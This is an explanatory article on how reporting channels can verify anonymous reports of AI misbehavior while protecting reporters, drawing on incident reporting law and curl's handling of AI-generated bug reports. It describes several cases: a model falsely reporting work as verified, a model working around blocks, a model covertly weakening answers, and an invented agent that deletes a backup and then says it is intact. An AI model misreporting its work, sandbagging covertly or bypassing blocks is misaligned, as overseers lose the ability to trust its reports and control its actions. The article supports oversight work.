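# Verifying anonymous reports of dangerous AI behavior without spreading false ones

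## What a report claims and how it can be wrong

A report of dangerous AI behavior describes an AI model doing something it should not have done, such as misleading a user, hiding an ability during a test or destroying data. People who use, test or build the models send these reports to a reporting channel, which is any body that receives them and decides what to do with them. The channel may be the company that trained the model (the developer), a regulator, a database of AI incidents or a newsroom. Some of the people best placed to see the behavior will report it only if nobody can trace the report to them. Anonymity makes verification (finding out whether a report is true) much harder, because an anonymous report is easy to invent.

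### Models, agents and transcripts

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes an input, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every possible next fragment. The software around it picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats. The same prompt can therefore give different answers on different runs, which engineers call nondeterminism. Besides what the user typed, the prompt usually includes a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the company offering the product places before the conversation and that the user does not normally see.

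An agent is a model that can act through tools. In Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the harness is the software that feeds the model its inputs, carries out its requests and returns the results. Each request, such as reading a file, running a command or sending an email, is a tool call. The transcript is the complete record of a run, including the model's outputs, its tool calls and their results. The guide distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of things when the agent stops. A transcript can end with "Your flight has been booked" even though the airline's database has no reservation, so a reporter who has only the transcript can't confirm that the agent did what it said.

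### What reporters claim

Most relevant reports claim deception, sandbagging, or an unsafe agent action. Deception is leading someone to a false belief in a way that serves a goal. For example, a coding agent might tell its user that all the tests passed when it ran none, so that the user will accept the work. Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability on an evaluation. A model might give wrong answers to chemistry problems it can solve because a high score would lead its developer to restrict it. An unsafe agent action is a harmful or forbidden act that a model carries out with tools, such as erasing a customer database to free up disk space.

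A report of deception, sandbagging or scheming (covertly pursuing goals that the developer or user does not share) is a claim about an AI's purpose as well as its conduct. An erased database, by contrast, is something an investigator can look for.

Some reports don't involve actual damage, and papers differ on whether to call such cases incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) counts near misses as incidents. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "incident" only for events that ended in harm, loss or a policy violation, and "flaw" for the wider class of conditions and behaviors that make a violation possible.

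### What anonymity gives and takes away

An anonymous reporter is unknown even to the people who run the reporting channel. A confidential reporter gives them a name, which they keep secret. A pseudonymous reporter keeps the same alias, which at least lets them tell when two messages come from the same person.

Wei and Heim list fear of reprisal and damage to reputation among the reasons for wanting anonymity, and find that people who decide against reporting commonly cite legal uncertainty and liability. In AI, a lot of money can also be at stake. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, 13 current and former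 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements silenced them. They added that whistleblower laws, which protect people who report illegal acts, did not help with risks that no law yet covered.

The same article describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) cites later firings at OpenAI as further evidence against self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and writes as an advocate. Even if he is wrong about a particular dismissal, employees who cannot tell whether their company punished a colleague for speaking up have reason to fear reporting under their own names.

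Insiders still talk, and *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. But only 3 of the 12 formal reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed allow anonymity.

Anonymity removes most of what people ordinarily use to judge a stranger's story. The people who receive a report have no named person to question when a detail does not fit, and they cannot easily tell five witnesses from one person writing five times. The reporter has no reputation at stake and faces no penalty for lying. Verification therefore depends more on the evidence than on the reporter. A log file, for example, can be checked for consistency whoever sent it.

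### Four questions, in order

A channel that has to judge such a report can work through four questions.

1. Is the evidence authentic? Did the named model really produce this text, or take this action?
2. Is the context complete? What came before the part on show, including any system prompt?
3. Does the behavior recur, and how often?
4. Does it mean what the reporter says it means?

Asking the questions in this order saves effort, because there is no point in measuring how often a forged conversation recurs. It also guards against the common mistake of treating a good answer to one question as a good answer to the next.

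Authentic text can mislead without its context. In March 2026, an exchange spread on social media in which Claude justified killing a human to achieve its goal, and Elon Musk called it "troubling". The OECD's *Claude AI's Hypothetical Endorsement of Harm Sparks Safety Concerns* (2026) notes that the user had asked a hypothetical question. Someone who saw a genuine screenshot of the answer without the question would get the wrong idea.

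A complete record may show behavior that is very rare. When Anthropic monitored its model Claude Mythos 5.1, it found one class of unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it checked. If a reporter's situation were no more likely than average to trigger the behavior, a channel that reran it 100 times would have less than a 1% chance of seeing it even once. Anyone who expected the channel to reproduce the behavior would then suspect an honest reporter of lying, even if the reporter had supplied a full log.

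A reporter can also misinterpret behavior that does recur. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a user who asked the model to rebuild a workflow for revenue reports. The model ran several static checks but never ran the workflow, then told the user that the change was "verified end-to-end". The workflow failed as soon as the user tried it. In a sample of 886 day-to-day uses, Anthropic counted 16, just under 2%, in which the model reported work as done or verified when it was not. Someone who called this deception would have real transcripts, full context and a measurable rate. Anthropic labels the episode as skipped verification, which is carelessness rather than dishonesty. But Anthropic is judging its own product, and the false statement in the transcript is compatible with either explanation.

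### How reports go wrong

In the crudest case, the report is forged. In June 2024, an error message posted on X seemed to expose a Russian propaganda account that had run out of credits for OpenAI's model GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024), someone had apparently written the message by hand. Its code was not valid JSON, the data format it imitated, and it got the model's name wrong. The original post drew five reposts, but posts about it spread at least a thousand times further. Forgers can also be more careful. Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* describes another hoax, a confession by a supposed delivery-app insider that got 86,000 upvotes on Reddit.

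Exaggeration is harder to catch because the attached transcript may be accurate even when the reporter's description of it is not. For example, the description might say that the AI "keeps doing" something it did twice, or that it deleted customer data when it deleted a test file.

In an honest misreading, the reporter describes the text accurately but is wrong about what caused it. NDTV's *Every Night They Kill Versions Of Me* covers a viral screenshot in which Claude, asked for its "darkest secret", replied with a poetic passage about the killing of its less compliant versions. The question invited a dark answer, and experts attributed the reply to training methods and saw no sign of machine awareness in it.

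Other misreadings are much easier to forgive because they get the behavior right and only the cause wrong. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported on a paragraph deep in the model's 319-page system card. When Fable 5 detected requests related to cutting-edge AI development, it would give weakened answers without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A researcher who noticed the drop in quality and reported sandbagging would have been right that the model was covertly holding back, but wrong about the cause, which was a restriction the developer had built in. A channel that marked the report "false" would have discarded an important finding because its explanation was mistaken.

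In staged prompting, the reporter, or whoever first made the screenshot, instructs the model to play a rogue AI, or leads it there over a long role-play, and then crops the instructions out. The model wrote every word of the transcript that remains. Researchers who probe models for weaknesses often set up such scenes, which is fine if they say so. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) had to screen out material from experiments for this reason in *Scheming in the wild*, their study of transcripts posted on X.

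Finally, a true report can look false because the event can no longer be reproduced. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and by June 11 had replaced the hidden weakening of answers with a visible switch to another model. A user who reported the weakened answers on June 10 would have been right, but a reporting channel's staff would have failed to reproduce them on June 12. Without Anthropic's public admission, they might well have closed the case.

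### The two costs

A channel can accept a false report (a false positive) or reject a true one (a false negative). Accepting a false report damages a developer that did nothing wrong, sends engineers looking for a fault that does not exist, and makes the public slower to believe the next report. Rejecting a true report leaves a dangerous behavior in place and convinces the reporter, and anyone the reporter talks to, that reporting is pointless.

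When the evidence is fixed, reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other, because some false reports look as convincing as some true ones. In a made-up example, a channel receives 100 reports, 20 of them true. Accepting every report with a plausible screenshot would let in 18 true reports and 30 false ones, while requiring a full log would let in only 9 true reports and 4 false ones. The stricter rule prevents 26 wrong acceptances but adds 9 wrong rejections, so it is better only if a wrong rejection does less than about 2.9 times as much harm as a wrong acceptance (26 divided by 9).

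How much evidence a report needs depends on what people will do if they accept it. Asking a developer to check its logs does little harm if the report is false, so weak evidence may be enough. Publicly accusing a named product requires much stronger evidence. Even a log check should require some evidence, though, since Wei and Heim warn that setting reporting thresholds too low can flood a system with reports.

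Better evidence can reduce both errors, but someone has to supply it. In consultations held by Longpre and colleagues, reporters wanted a simple form and recipients wanted comprehensive detail. Detail can also expose an anonymous reporter, because the full log that would settle the matter may contain a username, a file path or the name of a project that only a few people know about.

### The missing backup

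The example used from here on is invented. An anonymous user writes to a reporting channel about a coding agent, which writes and runs software. The user says that in 2 of about 40 sessions, the agent deleted a backup after being told to leave the backups alone, then said the backup was intact. The user attaches a screenshot and a partial log.

The story is plausible because similar behavior has been documented, but someone making it up could have read about that behavior too. Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected a post about a coding agent that twice confirmed it had saved files to disk when it had not. In 9 of the 886 uses Anthropic sampled, the model worked around a block instead of stopping.

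The user claims that the agent acted unsafely and that it deceived them, and either claim could be true without the other. The agent may have deleted the backup and then checked the wrong folder, in which case its assurance that the backup was intact was false but not deceptive. The reported rate of 2 in about 40 sessions is roughly 5%, but "about" suggests that the user did not keep count, and there is no evidence yet that the sessions were alike. The screenshot shows the agent's assurance. The log contains a delete command but begins partway through the session, so the user's account is so far the only evidence that the agent was told to leave the backups alone.

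## Taking in a report while keeping the reporter anonymous

The way a channel takes in reports limits what it can check afterwards. The log that came with the backup report, for example, begins partway through the session, so the next step is to ask the user for the rest. If the user sent the report through a web form that leaves no way to reply, nobody can ask, and the claim stays unsettled even though one more file might have settled it.

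### What the channel learns about the reporter

A channel that takes the reporter's name in confidence can check a report most thoroughly. Its staff can confirm that the person has the job or account they describe, interview them, and find other witnesses with the reporter's help. But this creates a record of the name, which a hacker, a careless employee or a court order can expose. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers reports from the company's own personnel. Its European appendix promises to keep a reporter's identity within the authorized team "except where disclosure is required by law". A channel that promises more than that probably can't keep its promise.

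Even within the reporting channel, few people need to know the reporter's name. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, recommends that investigators who know a whistleblower's identity keep it to themselves, to limit retaliation and avoid tainting the investigation. An engineer searching a log for a deleted backup, for example, doesn't need to know who reported the deletion.

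When a reporter uses a lasting alias, nobody can confirm where the person works, and one person can run several aliases. But the staff can ask questions, compare the answers with earlier messages, and consider whether previous reports under the same alias proved accurate. The risk of exposing the reporter's identity grows with each message, because small details combine. Suppose a reporter at a company with 4,000 employees mentions a time zone, a programming language and a week of leave, each of which fits one employee in ten. If the three facts are unrelated, only about 4 people fit all of them (4,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

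A fully anonymous report with no return path exposes the reporter least, but the channel can't ask the reporter for more information. The reporter may still be identifiable from the attached files or the wording of the report, and the developer can search its own logs for the session. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, a collection of cases from an organization that helps AI insiders find legal advice, includes a February 2026 press account of a search for leakers at OpenAI. The company's security team reportedly gave a custom version of ChatGPT access to internal Slack messages, emails and documents, then fed it news articles to work out which employees had access to the leaked information. The account rests on a single anonymous source, but the method is easy to copy, so a channel should assume that a developer can run the same search on any text the channel passes along word for word.

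Another option is to leave the reporter's name with someone who has no power over them. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US airlines, handed its voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and with some exceptions the regulator cannot use them to punish anyone. Wei and Heim call the system the gold standard of voluntary reporting and count more than 2 million reports since 1975.

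NASA also runs a version of the system for railroads, but only 23 of 800 US railroad companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing than the railroads, because developers compete hard and are reluctant to share technical information. People who study aviation reports to find common hazards can also tolerate some wrong reports, because no single report matters much. The people running an AI reporting channel may have to accuse a named product, so they can't rely on the number of reports to make up for a few wrong ones.

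### Why a mailbox matters more than the form

A two-way anonymous mailbox lets a channel's staff question a reporter without learning the reporter's identity or contact details. In a typical design, the software generates a random case code when the reporter submits the form, and displays it once. The reporter later returns to the site and enters the code to read and answer the staff's questions. The code must be too long to guess. Six words drawn at random from a list of 7,776, for example, allow about 2 × 10²³ combinations. The channel must also avoid recording visitors' network addresses, which could identify the reporter.

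Strictly speaking, the code makes the reporter pseudonymous, not anonymous, because it links their messages together. But the pseudonym lasts for only one case, so details that could identify the reporter have less time to accumulate.

Following up with reporters through an anonymous mailbox can greatly increase the number of complete reports. In a made-up example, a channel needs eight details to test a claim, and reporters supply each one unprompted 70% of the time. If the omissions are independent, only about 6 reports in 100 arrive complete (0.7 to the eighth power). If 60% of the remaining reporters then open the mailbox and fill in everything missing, the total rises to about 62 in 100. To match that with the form alone, reporters would have to supply each detail about 94% of the time, which a redesigned form is unlikely to achieve. Real reporters won't fill every gap, because some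 never recorded the settings or kept the log, but a form can't recover those details either.

Follow-up also lets the staff ask questions they could not have put on a form in advance. In the backup case, they might notice that the log shows the agent changing folders just before the delete command, and ask what was in the second folder. Someone who was there can often answer easily, but someone who invented the story has to produce an answer that fits the evidence already sent. "Where was the backup?" is a better question than "Was the backup in the archive folder?", which gives a forger the answer. Failing to remember is weak evidence of lying, since honest people forget folder names.

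The main weakness of a mailbox is that people don't come back to it. It helps to give a date for the first questions on the confirmation page and keep to it. The form should start with evidence that may soon disappear. A developer can change a model within days, as Anthropic did when it replaced Fable 5's hidden restriction, and an agent's software may delete old logs.

### What existing forms collect

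Most existing forms were not built for this kind of exchange. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems, including an OECD framework that has no public submission form. Only three allow anonymity: Anthropic's form on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne, the AI Incident Database, and the form of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. None of the three clearly suits the backup report. The survey classifies the Anthropic and CERT/CC forms as taking vulnerabilities, which are mainly security weaknesses. It describes the database as a collection of incidents that have already appeared in the news, so the database is little use to someone whose story has not been published.

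The forms vary widely in length. OpenAI's form on the platform Bugcrowd has 4 required fields, while the one from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has 18 to 20. Counting optional fields, the forms range from 7 to 53 fields.

Yet most of the forms ask only for the model's name, or leave the rest to a free-text box. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a problem they also need the version, the access route (such as a website, a programming interface or another company's product) and the location, which determines the applicable law. The name "Claude" covers several model families and versions, some with an extended thinking mode, and people reach them through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or products such as the code editor Cursor. A report that leaves open three versions, two modes and three access routes could describe 18 setups. Testing each setup 100 times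 would take 1,800 runs, compared with 100 if the form had asked for all three details.

Recipients also told the researchers that they need to know whether a claim is already public or soon will be, because that affects which reports they handle first. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms include a question about this.

### FLARE-AI

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool, to fix some of these problems. It opens with three yes-or-no questions:

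1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

If a reporter answers yes to the question about abuse material, the tool blocks the submission and directs them to the proper authorities, because possessing such material can be a crime. The answers about harm and bad intent determine which fields appear next. Only 6 fields are required, but a reporter can fill in up to 30. The optional fields include steps to reproduce the behavior, session identifiers and plans for publication.

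FLARE-AI stores nothing by default. The reporter downloads the finished report and chooses whether to send it to developers, security agencies or incident databases, some of which the tool preselects. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, July 2026) described the tool as a working demo that delivered reports to only a few organizations.

FLARE-AI routes reports but does not verify them. If someone forges a screenshot, the tool can help them send it to a dozen organizations at once, and an organization that hears the same story from several others may mistake the copies for independent confirmation. The paper's sample report carries a unique identifier, which recipients could compare to tell whether they have the same report.

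FLARE-AI stores nothing, which protects the reporter if its servers are breached but also means it can't provide a mailbox for follow-up questions. Follow-up depends on the recipient and on any contact details the reporter leaves. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that some recipients will need more information than a form can reasonably collect.

The tool also may not fully protect reporters' anonymity. The main text of the paper says that people can generate reports without identifying themselves, but the technical appendix lists a "reporter identifier" among the core required fields. The appendix says the system protects identifiers with a one-way hash, a calculation that turns text into a scrambled string and is impractical to reverse. This protects email addresses poorly, because someone with a company's staff directory can hash every address in it and look for a match, unless the operator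 has mixed a secret key into the calculation. A randomly generated case code would avoid the problem, because there is no directory of random codes to search.

### An intake list for the missing backup

A channel could use the list below for the backup report. Each item helps the channel reproduce the behavior, check whether the evidence is genuine, or judge how urgent the report is.

| Item | What to ask the user | Serves |
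|---|---|---|
| Exact input | Every message typed, including the instruction to leave the backups alone, and any file of standing instructions | Reproduction |
| Model version | The full version name from the log or settings page | Reproduction |
| Access route | The developer's own app, its programming interface or another company's code editor | Reproduction |
| Settings | Any thinking mode, and whether the agent could run commands without approval | Reproduction |
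| Time | The date of each session first; the exact time later, if needed | Reproduction, authentication |
| Tools and files | The commands and folders available to the agent, and where the backup was | Reproduction |
| Number of attempts | All sessions, including those where nothing happened, and how many involved backups | Reproduction |
| Complete log | The original file from the start of the session, rather than pasted text | Reproduction, authentication |
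| Trace of the outcome | A folder listing or a record from the backup software showing that the backup is gone | Authentication |
| Session identifier | Whether the user has one, without sending it yet | Authentication |
| Publicity | Whether the claim is public or soon will be, and whether the developer knows | Urgency |
| Continuing danger | Whether the agent can still reach other backups | Urgency |

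The number of attempts is easy to overlook because people who report a fault rarely mention the days when everything worked. If the agent could reach a backup in only 10 of the user's about 40 sessions, the deletion rate is 20% in those sessions, compared with 5% across all of them, and an investigator needs far fewer runs to have a good chance of seeing the deletion.

Some of these details help the developer identify the reporter as well as the fault. The date may be enough to establish which version was running, whereas the exact minute could single out one customer's session. It makes sense to ask for the less revealing detail first, and to explain the risk before asking for more. The clearest example is the session identifier, which may lead straight to the user's account even though it may also be the best evidence the user has.

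Twelve items are too many for a first form. A sensible first form would ask for a description of what happened, the model version, the access route and the date, and include the two questions about urgency. It would also tell the user to save the complete log unaltered, even if they are not ready to send it. The channel can ask for the rest later through the mailbox. It doesn't need the user's name, employer or job title at this stage, and if it doesn't collect them, they can't be stolen or subpoenaed from it.

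### The official channels

Several governments and companies now run their own reporting channels. These channels differ in who may use them, and the rules that let people report anonymously seldom require anyone to check whether a report is true.

The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act for the largest models, opened a whistleblower tool in November 2025. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the tool is for people with a professional connection to the providers of general-purpose models, or of other AI systems that the office supervises. They can report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents and answer questions through a secure inbox. According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the office confirms receipt within 7 working days, states within 14 whether the case falls within its powers,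 and provides feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's general protection against retaliation has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act.

It is less clear how far the EU AI Office must investigate. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) tells insiders that the office "will investigate and rectify any breaches". The Commission's page promises confidentiality and progress updates but states no duty to verify a report. AIWI, which advised on the channel's policies, says that the protections looked promising on paper but that it could not verify them in practice. It also reports that three dedicated staff members receive all the reports and that people outside the EU may use the tool, although EU protection against retaliation does not cover them.

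Ordinary users have a separate route, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, but it requires a name and contact details. It also excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55 of the Act, which contain the duties of general-purpose model providers. Companies that build products on these models can complain about those duties through another channel, but members of the public who only use the models cannot.

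The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It lets anyone report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services and gives certain employees other ways to report. A report to the office must give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The bill does not require the reporter's name, and the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal that accepts these reports confidentially.

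The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow and mostly concerns death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, and only if the episode shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. An agent that misleads a customer about a backup falls well short of the definition.

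The law also says the office "shall review" incident reports from developers but "may review" those from the public, so the office can lawfully leave a report from the public unread. The law does not define even the mandatory review as verification.

Employees get more if they qualify as "covered employees." Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must let them report anonymously inside the company and must send them monthly updates on the investigation. They can also use the state attorney general's whistleblower hotline. But the term includes only people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who comes across evidence of such a risk has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Even for covered employees, the company under suspicion conducts the internal investigation, and the law that requires the monthly updates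 sets no standard for how well it must investigate.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to write rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

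The office must also give the public a way to report. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same four required items as in California, and the reporter's name is again not one of them. Whether a reporter can stay anonymous in practice will depend on how the office builds the system. The duty to provide a reporting channel does not by itself require the office to verify the reports it receives.

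New York's final RAISE Act may protect employees less than an earlier bill did. Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* described an earlier bill that barred large developers from retaliating against employees who disclosed AI risks. No section heading in the final version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, mentions employee protection. Staff who lose their jobs after raising concerns may still be able to sue under the state's general labor law, which Debevoise lists among the risks for employers.

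**Company policies.** OpenAI's policy covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. Its Integrity Line accepts anonymous reports and lets the compliance team send questions back to the reporter. The company says it has no access to metadata that could identify the reporter.

What happens next depends on how OpenAI classifies the report. For misconduct, which includes intentional violations of its AI safety policies, an investigator gathers documents and interviews people, although a report that is too vague may go no further. For an "AI safety concern", such as a model that produces unsafe or misleading output, the compliance team consults experts to determine whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI says this is "not considered a formal investigation". An employee who reports that a model is sandbagging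 could therefore learn who is handling the matter even if no one has established whether the model did it. Employees who suspect that a colleague knowingly broke a safety rule should say so, because that allegation can lead to fact-finding.

**Independent intermediaries.** Some organizations act as intermediaries between the reporter and the channel. AIWI connects insiders with lawyers who work for free, and lets the insiders stay anonymous. Psst, a nonprofit, lets technology workers deposit information in an encrypted store. An intermediary that knows who the reporter is can sometimes vouch for them. For example, a lawyer might confirm to a newsroom, with the client's permission, that the client works on the model in question. The newsroom then has a reason to take the report seriously without knowing the reporter's name, but it still has to check the evidence, since real employees can be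 mistaken. None of the laws above requires an intermediary to check the evidence for the newsroom.

The user with the missing backup fits almost none of these arrangements. The EU's whistleblower tool requires a professional connection to the provider, which a customer probably lacks, and the complaint tool requires a name. The deletion is too small for California's portal and almost certainly too small for New York's. OpenAI's Integrity Line would be closed to a customer even if the agent were an OpenAI product. That leaves the developer's ordinary support desk, a newsroom or an independent channel willing to take anonymous reports. All three can decide how much effort to put into checking whether the report is true.

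## Sorting reports when most are wrong

An organization that takes in reports of AI misbehavior is likely to get more than its staff can investigate, and many will be wrong. It has to triage them, sorting them by urgency and promise before investigating any fully.

The curl project, which makes a free program for transferring data over the internet, has had to sort security reports under heavy pressure and largely in public. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it, estimates that curl has about thirty billion installations, but only a handful of people read its security reports. In less than two years, they faced a flood of bad reports and then a flood of good ones.

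### The two floods at curl

Curl's bug bounty began in 2019 and by July 2025 had paid more than $90,000 for reports of 81 genuine security flaws. But *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) reported that about 20% of that year's submissions were "AI slop", plausible-looking reports that a language model had made up, and that only about 5% of all submissions had proved genuine. Three or four of the security team's seven members spent between half an hour and three hours each on every report, for a total of 1.5 to 12 person-hours. When one report in twenty is real, the team spends 30 to 240 person-hours for every real flaw.

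Stenberg has said that the share of reports confirmed fell from above 15% to below 5%. Stenberg's (2025) *[Daniel's week] November 28, 2025* gives a slightly smaller fall, from almost 13% of 86 reports in 2024 to below 6% of the 140 received by then in 2025. On that count, the team found about 11 real flaws in 2024 and at most 8 in 2025, while unconfirmed reports rose from about 75 to more than 130. Stenberg classed only 28 of the 2025 reports as slop. He suspected that many of the others also came from people an AI had misled, but he couldn't prove it.

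In May 2025 curl began asking reporters whether they had used AI, and Stenberg began banning people who sent slop. He published a list of examples, which had 21 entries by July, and in January 2026 the project threatened to ridicule time-wasters in public. The bad reports kept coming. Someone with a ban or a poor reputation score on HackerOne, the platform curl used, could open a new account. Many senders also seemed to believe they were helping, and people who think their reports are correct have little reason to fear a penalty for false ones.

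Curl stopped paying for bug reports at the end of January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes a notice in which the project blamed the bounty for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". At the same time, curl moved its reports to GitHub, a code-sharing site, then back to HackerOne on March 1.

Fewer reports arrived in February. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) could not tell whether the lack of a reward or the new address had deterred people. The new inbox also received some slop (Stenberg (2026), *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*). A month later, no reporter had complained about not being paid, but Stenberg still thought it "way too early" to draw conclusions (Stenberg (2026), *[Daniel's week] March 13, 2026*).

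Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April slop was no longer a problem and the share of reports confirmed had recovered to about 15–16%, even though almost every reporter now used AI. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate.

Better AI tools probably explain much of the recovery. The tools improved over the same months, and when Stenberg asked around, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same trend. curl's decision about its own bounty can't have caused that. His poll was informal, though, and ending the payments may still have driven away people who were guessing for money. curl also changed platforms twice in that period, and nobody tested the effect of ending the bounty alone.

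The good reports wore the team out. In May, Stenberg counted more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and was spending almost all his working time on them (*curl up 2026 summary*, 2026). The team can close a false report once someone shows it is false, but for a real one they must also write a fix, work out when the flaw first appeared and publish an explanation. Stenberg was worried about his teammates, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours.

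Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, therefore announced that curl would handle no vulnerability reports from July 1 until August 3, even in an emergency, except for customers with paid support contracts. After the pause, Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers felt relief within days and returned to work they had neglected. One person wrote to his private address anyway, and he ignored the email. He knew of no emergency during the month, but conceded that nobody could yet say whether attackers had benefited.

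The backlog he feared did not appear. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, counted seven reports in the first week after reopening, one of which the team had confirmed. At the spring rate, about thirty people would have had something to report in July. Most did not report it that week, and it is unclear whether they gave up, waited or went elsewhere.

By October the maintainers were overloaded again. Since October 26 they have asked people to report flaws of low and medium severity in public, where outsiders can help assess them, and to report only high and critical ones privately. Stenberg says the team could quickly rate over 90% of recent years' submissions below "high". By November the team had confirmed 81 flaws in 2026, as many as the bounty had produced in about six years.

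### What carries over to an anonymous channel

Rewards attract people who have nothing to report. The average curl award was about $1,100, so a guess with a 5% chance of success was worth about $55 for a few minutes with a chatbot. A channel for reports of AI misbehavior would do better not to pay for them. Some people would still send false reports to get attention or to embarrass a rival or former employer, and they may put more work into a forgery than someone after $55 would.

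Bans are even less effective in an anonymous channel than they were at curl, because a fully anonymous reporter starts afresh with every submission, while a banned HackerOne user has to open another account.

Copying curl's summer pause would be risky because the evidence for a report about an AI model may disappear during the break, whereas a flaw in published code would remain. If the staff need a rest, they can keep the form open, include instructions on what evidence to save, and pause only the assessment. curl's public handling of minor reports is also a poor fit, because it would let outsiders help identify the sender as well as assess the report.

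It no longer makes sense to reject reports because an AI seems to have written them. Every one of the hundreds of reports that curl received in the months before Stenberg discussed the matter in autumn 2026 involved AI to some extent, and most were accurate, if far too long. Anonymous reporters have an extra reason to let a model rewrite their text, since it can hide a recognizable style. (They should not use the chatbot of the company they are reporting.)

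The staff also need to decide what counts as a wrong report. In November 2026 Anthropic's automated scanner sent curl 45 vulnerability reports at once. The maintainers confirmed 5 as vulnerabilities and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs. Another 3 were not bugs, and the last one had the facts backwards, so following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about. Only 11% of the reports described a real vulnerability, but 91% described a real problem. Someone who reports deception when the agent merely skipped a check has similarly found a real problem but misclassified it.

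### Substitutes for a name

Most people who report flaws to curl are strangers, and many use pseudonyms. Stenberg considers this unimportant because the team needs to know whether the problem is real, and it can often find out by running the code. Checking reports about AI models is harder, but a channel that receives them can use some of the same substitutes for knowing who the reporter is.

**A working reproduction** is the best of them. On September 15, 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a serious flaw to curl and included a complete package for triggering it. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and shortened its release schedule by two weeks. Building such a package used to be the hard part of a reporter's work, but Stenberg says it now takes a prompt or two.

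If the channel accepted only reports of AI behavior that could be reproduced, it would exclude anyone who saw something rare, like the user with the missing backup, and any insider who saw an unreleased model misbehave on a system the channel can't use. It would also accept some staged scenes, because a model secretly instructed to play a villain may do so every time.

**A track record under an alias** gives a reporter something to lose. If someone has sent four accurate reports under the same alias, the fifth deserves a quicker look. But most of curl's reporters have never sent it a report before, and someone inside an AI company may have only one thing to report in their whole career. Requiring a track record would exclude that person but admit a forger who had patiently built one with small, true reports. It would also push honest people to keep using the same alias, which makes them easier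 to identify.

**A deposit**, which the channel refunds if the report proves sound, would make guessing expensive. At curl's average award, a deposit of just under $60 would have wiped out the expected profit on a guess with a 5% chance of being right. Stenberg considered the idea in 2025 but thought it hostile for an open project, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to handle the money. Without a bounty, an honest reporter with an even chance of proving the case would lose half the deposit on average. A deposit would also shut out people who can't afford to lose it, and most ways of paying would leave a record of the reporter's name.

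Stenberg wants reporting systems to have **rate limits** and a minimum account age. One report a day per account is enough for most honest people, but that limit does little to stop someone with twenty accounts. A minimum account age turns away new users with urgent reports. Limiting submissions by network address requires recording addresses, at least briefly, and penalizes people who share one through a privacy tool. Capping the total number of reports is worse, because anyone who wants to silence other reporters can fill the quota.

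An anonymous channel should not require any of these, but it can use them to decide which reports to review first. It can start with reports that include a reproduction of the behavior and still consider those that don't.

### How many wrong reports get past a good filter

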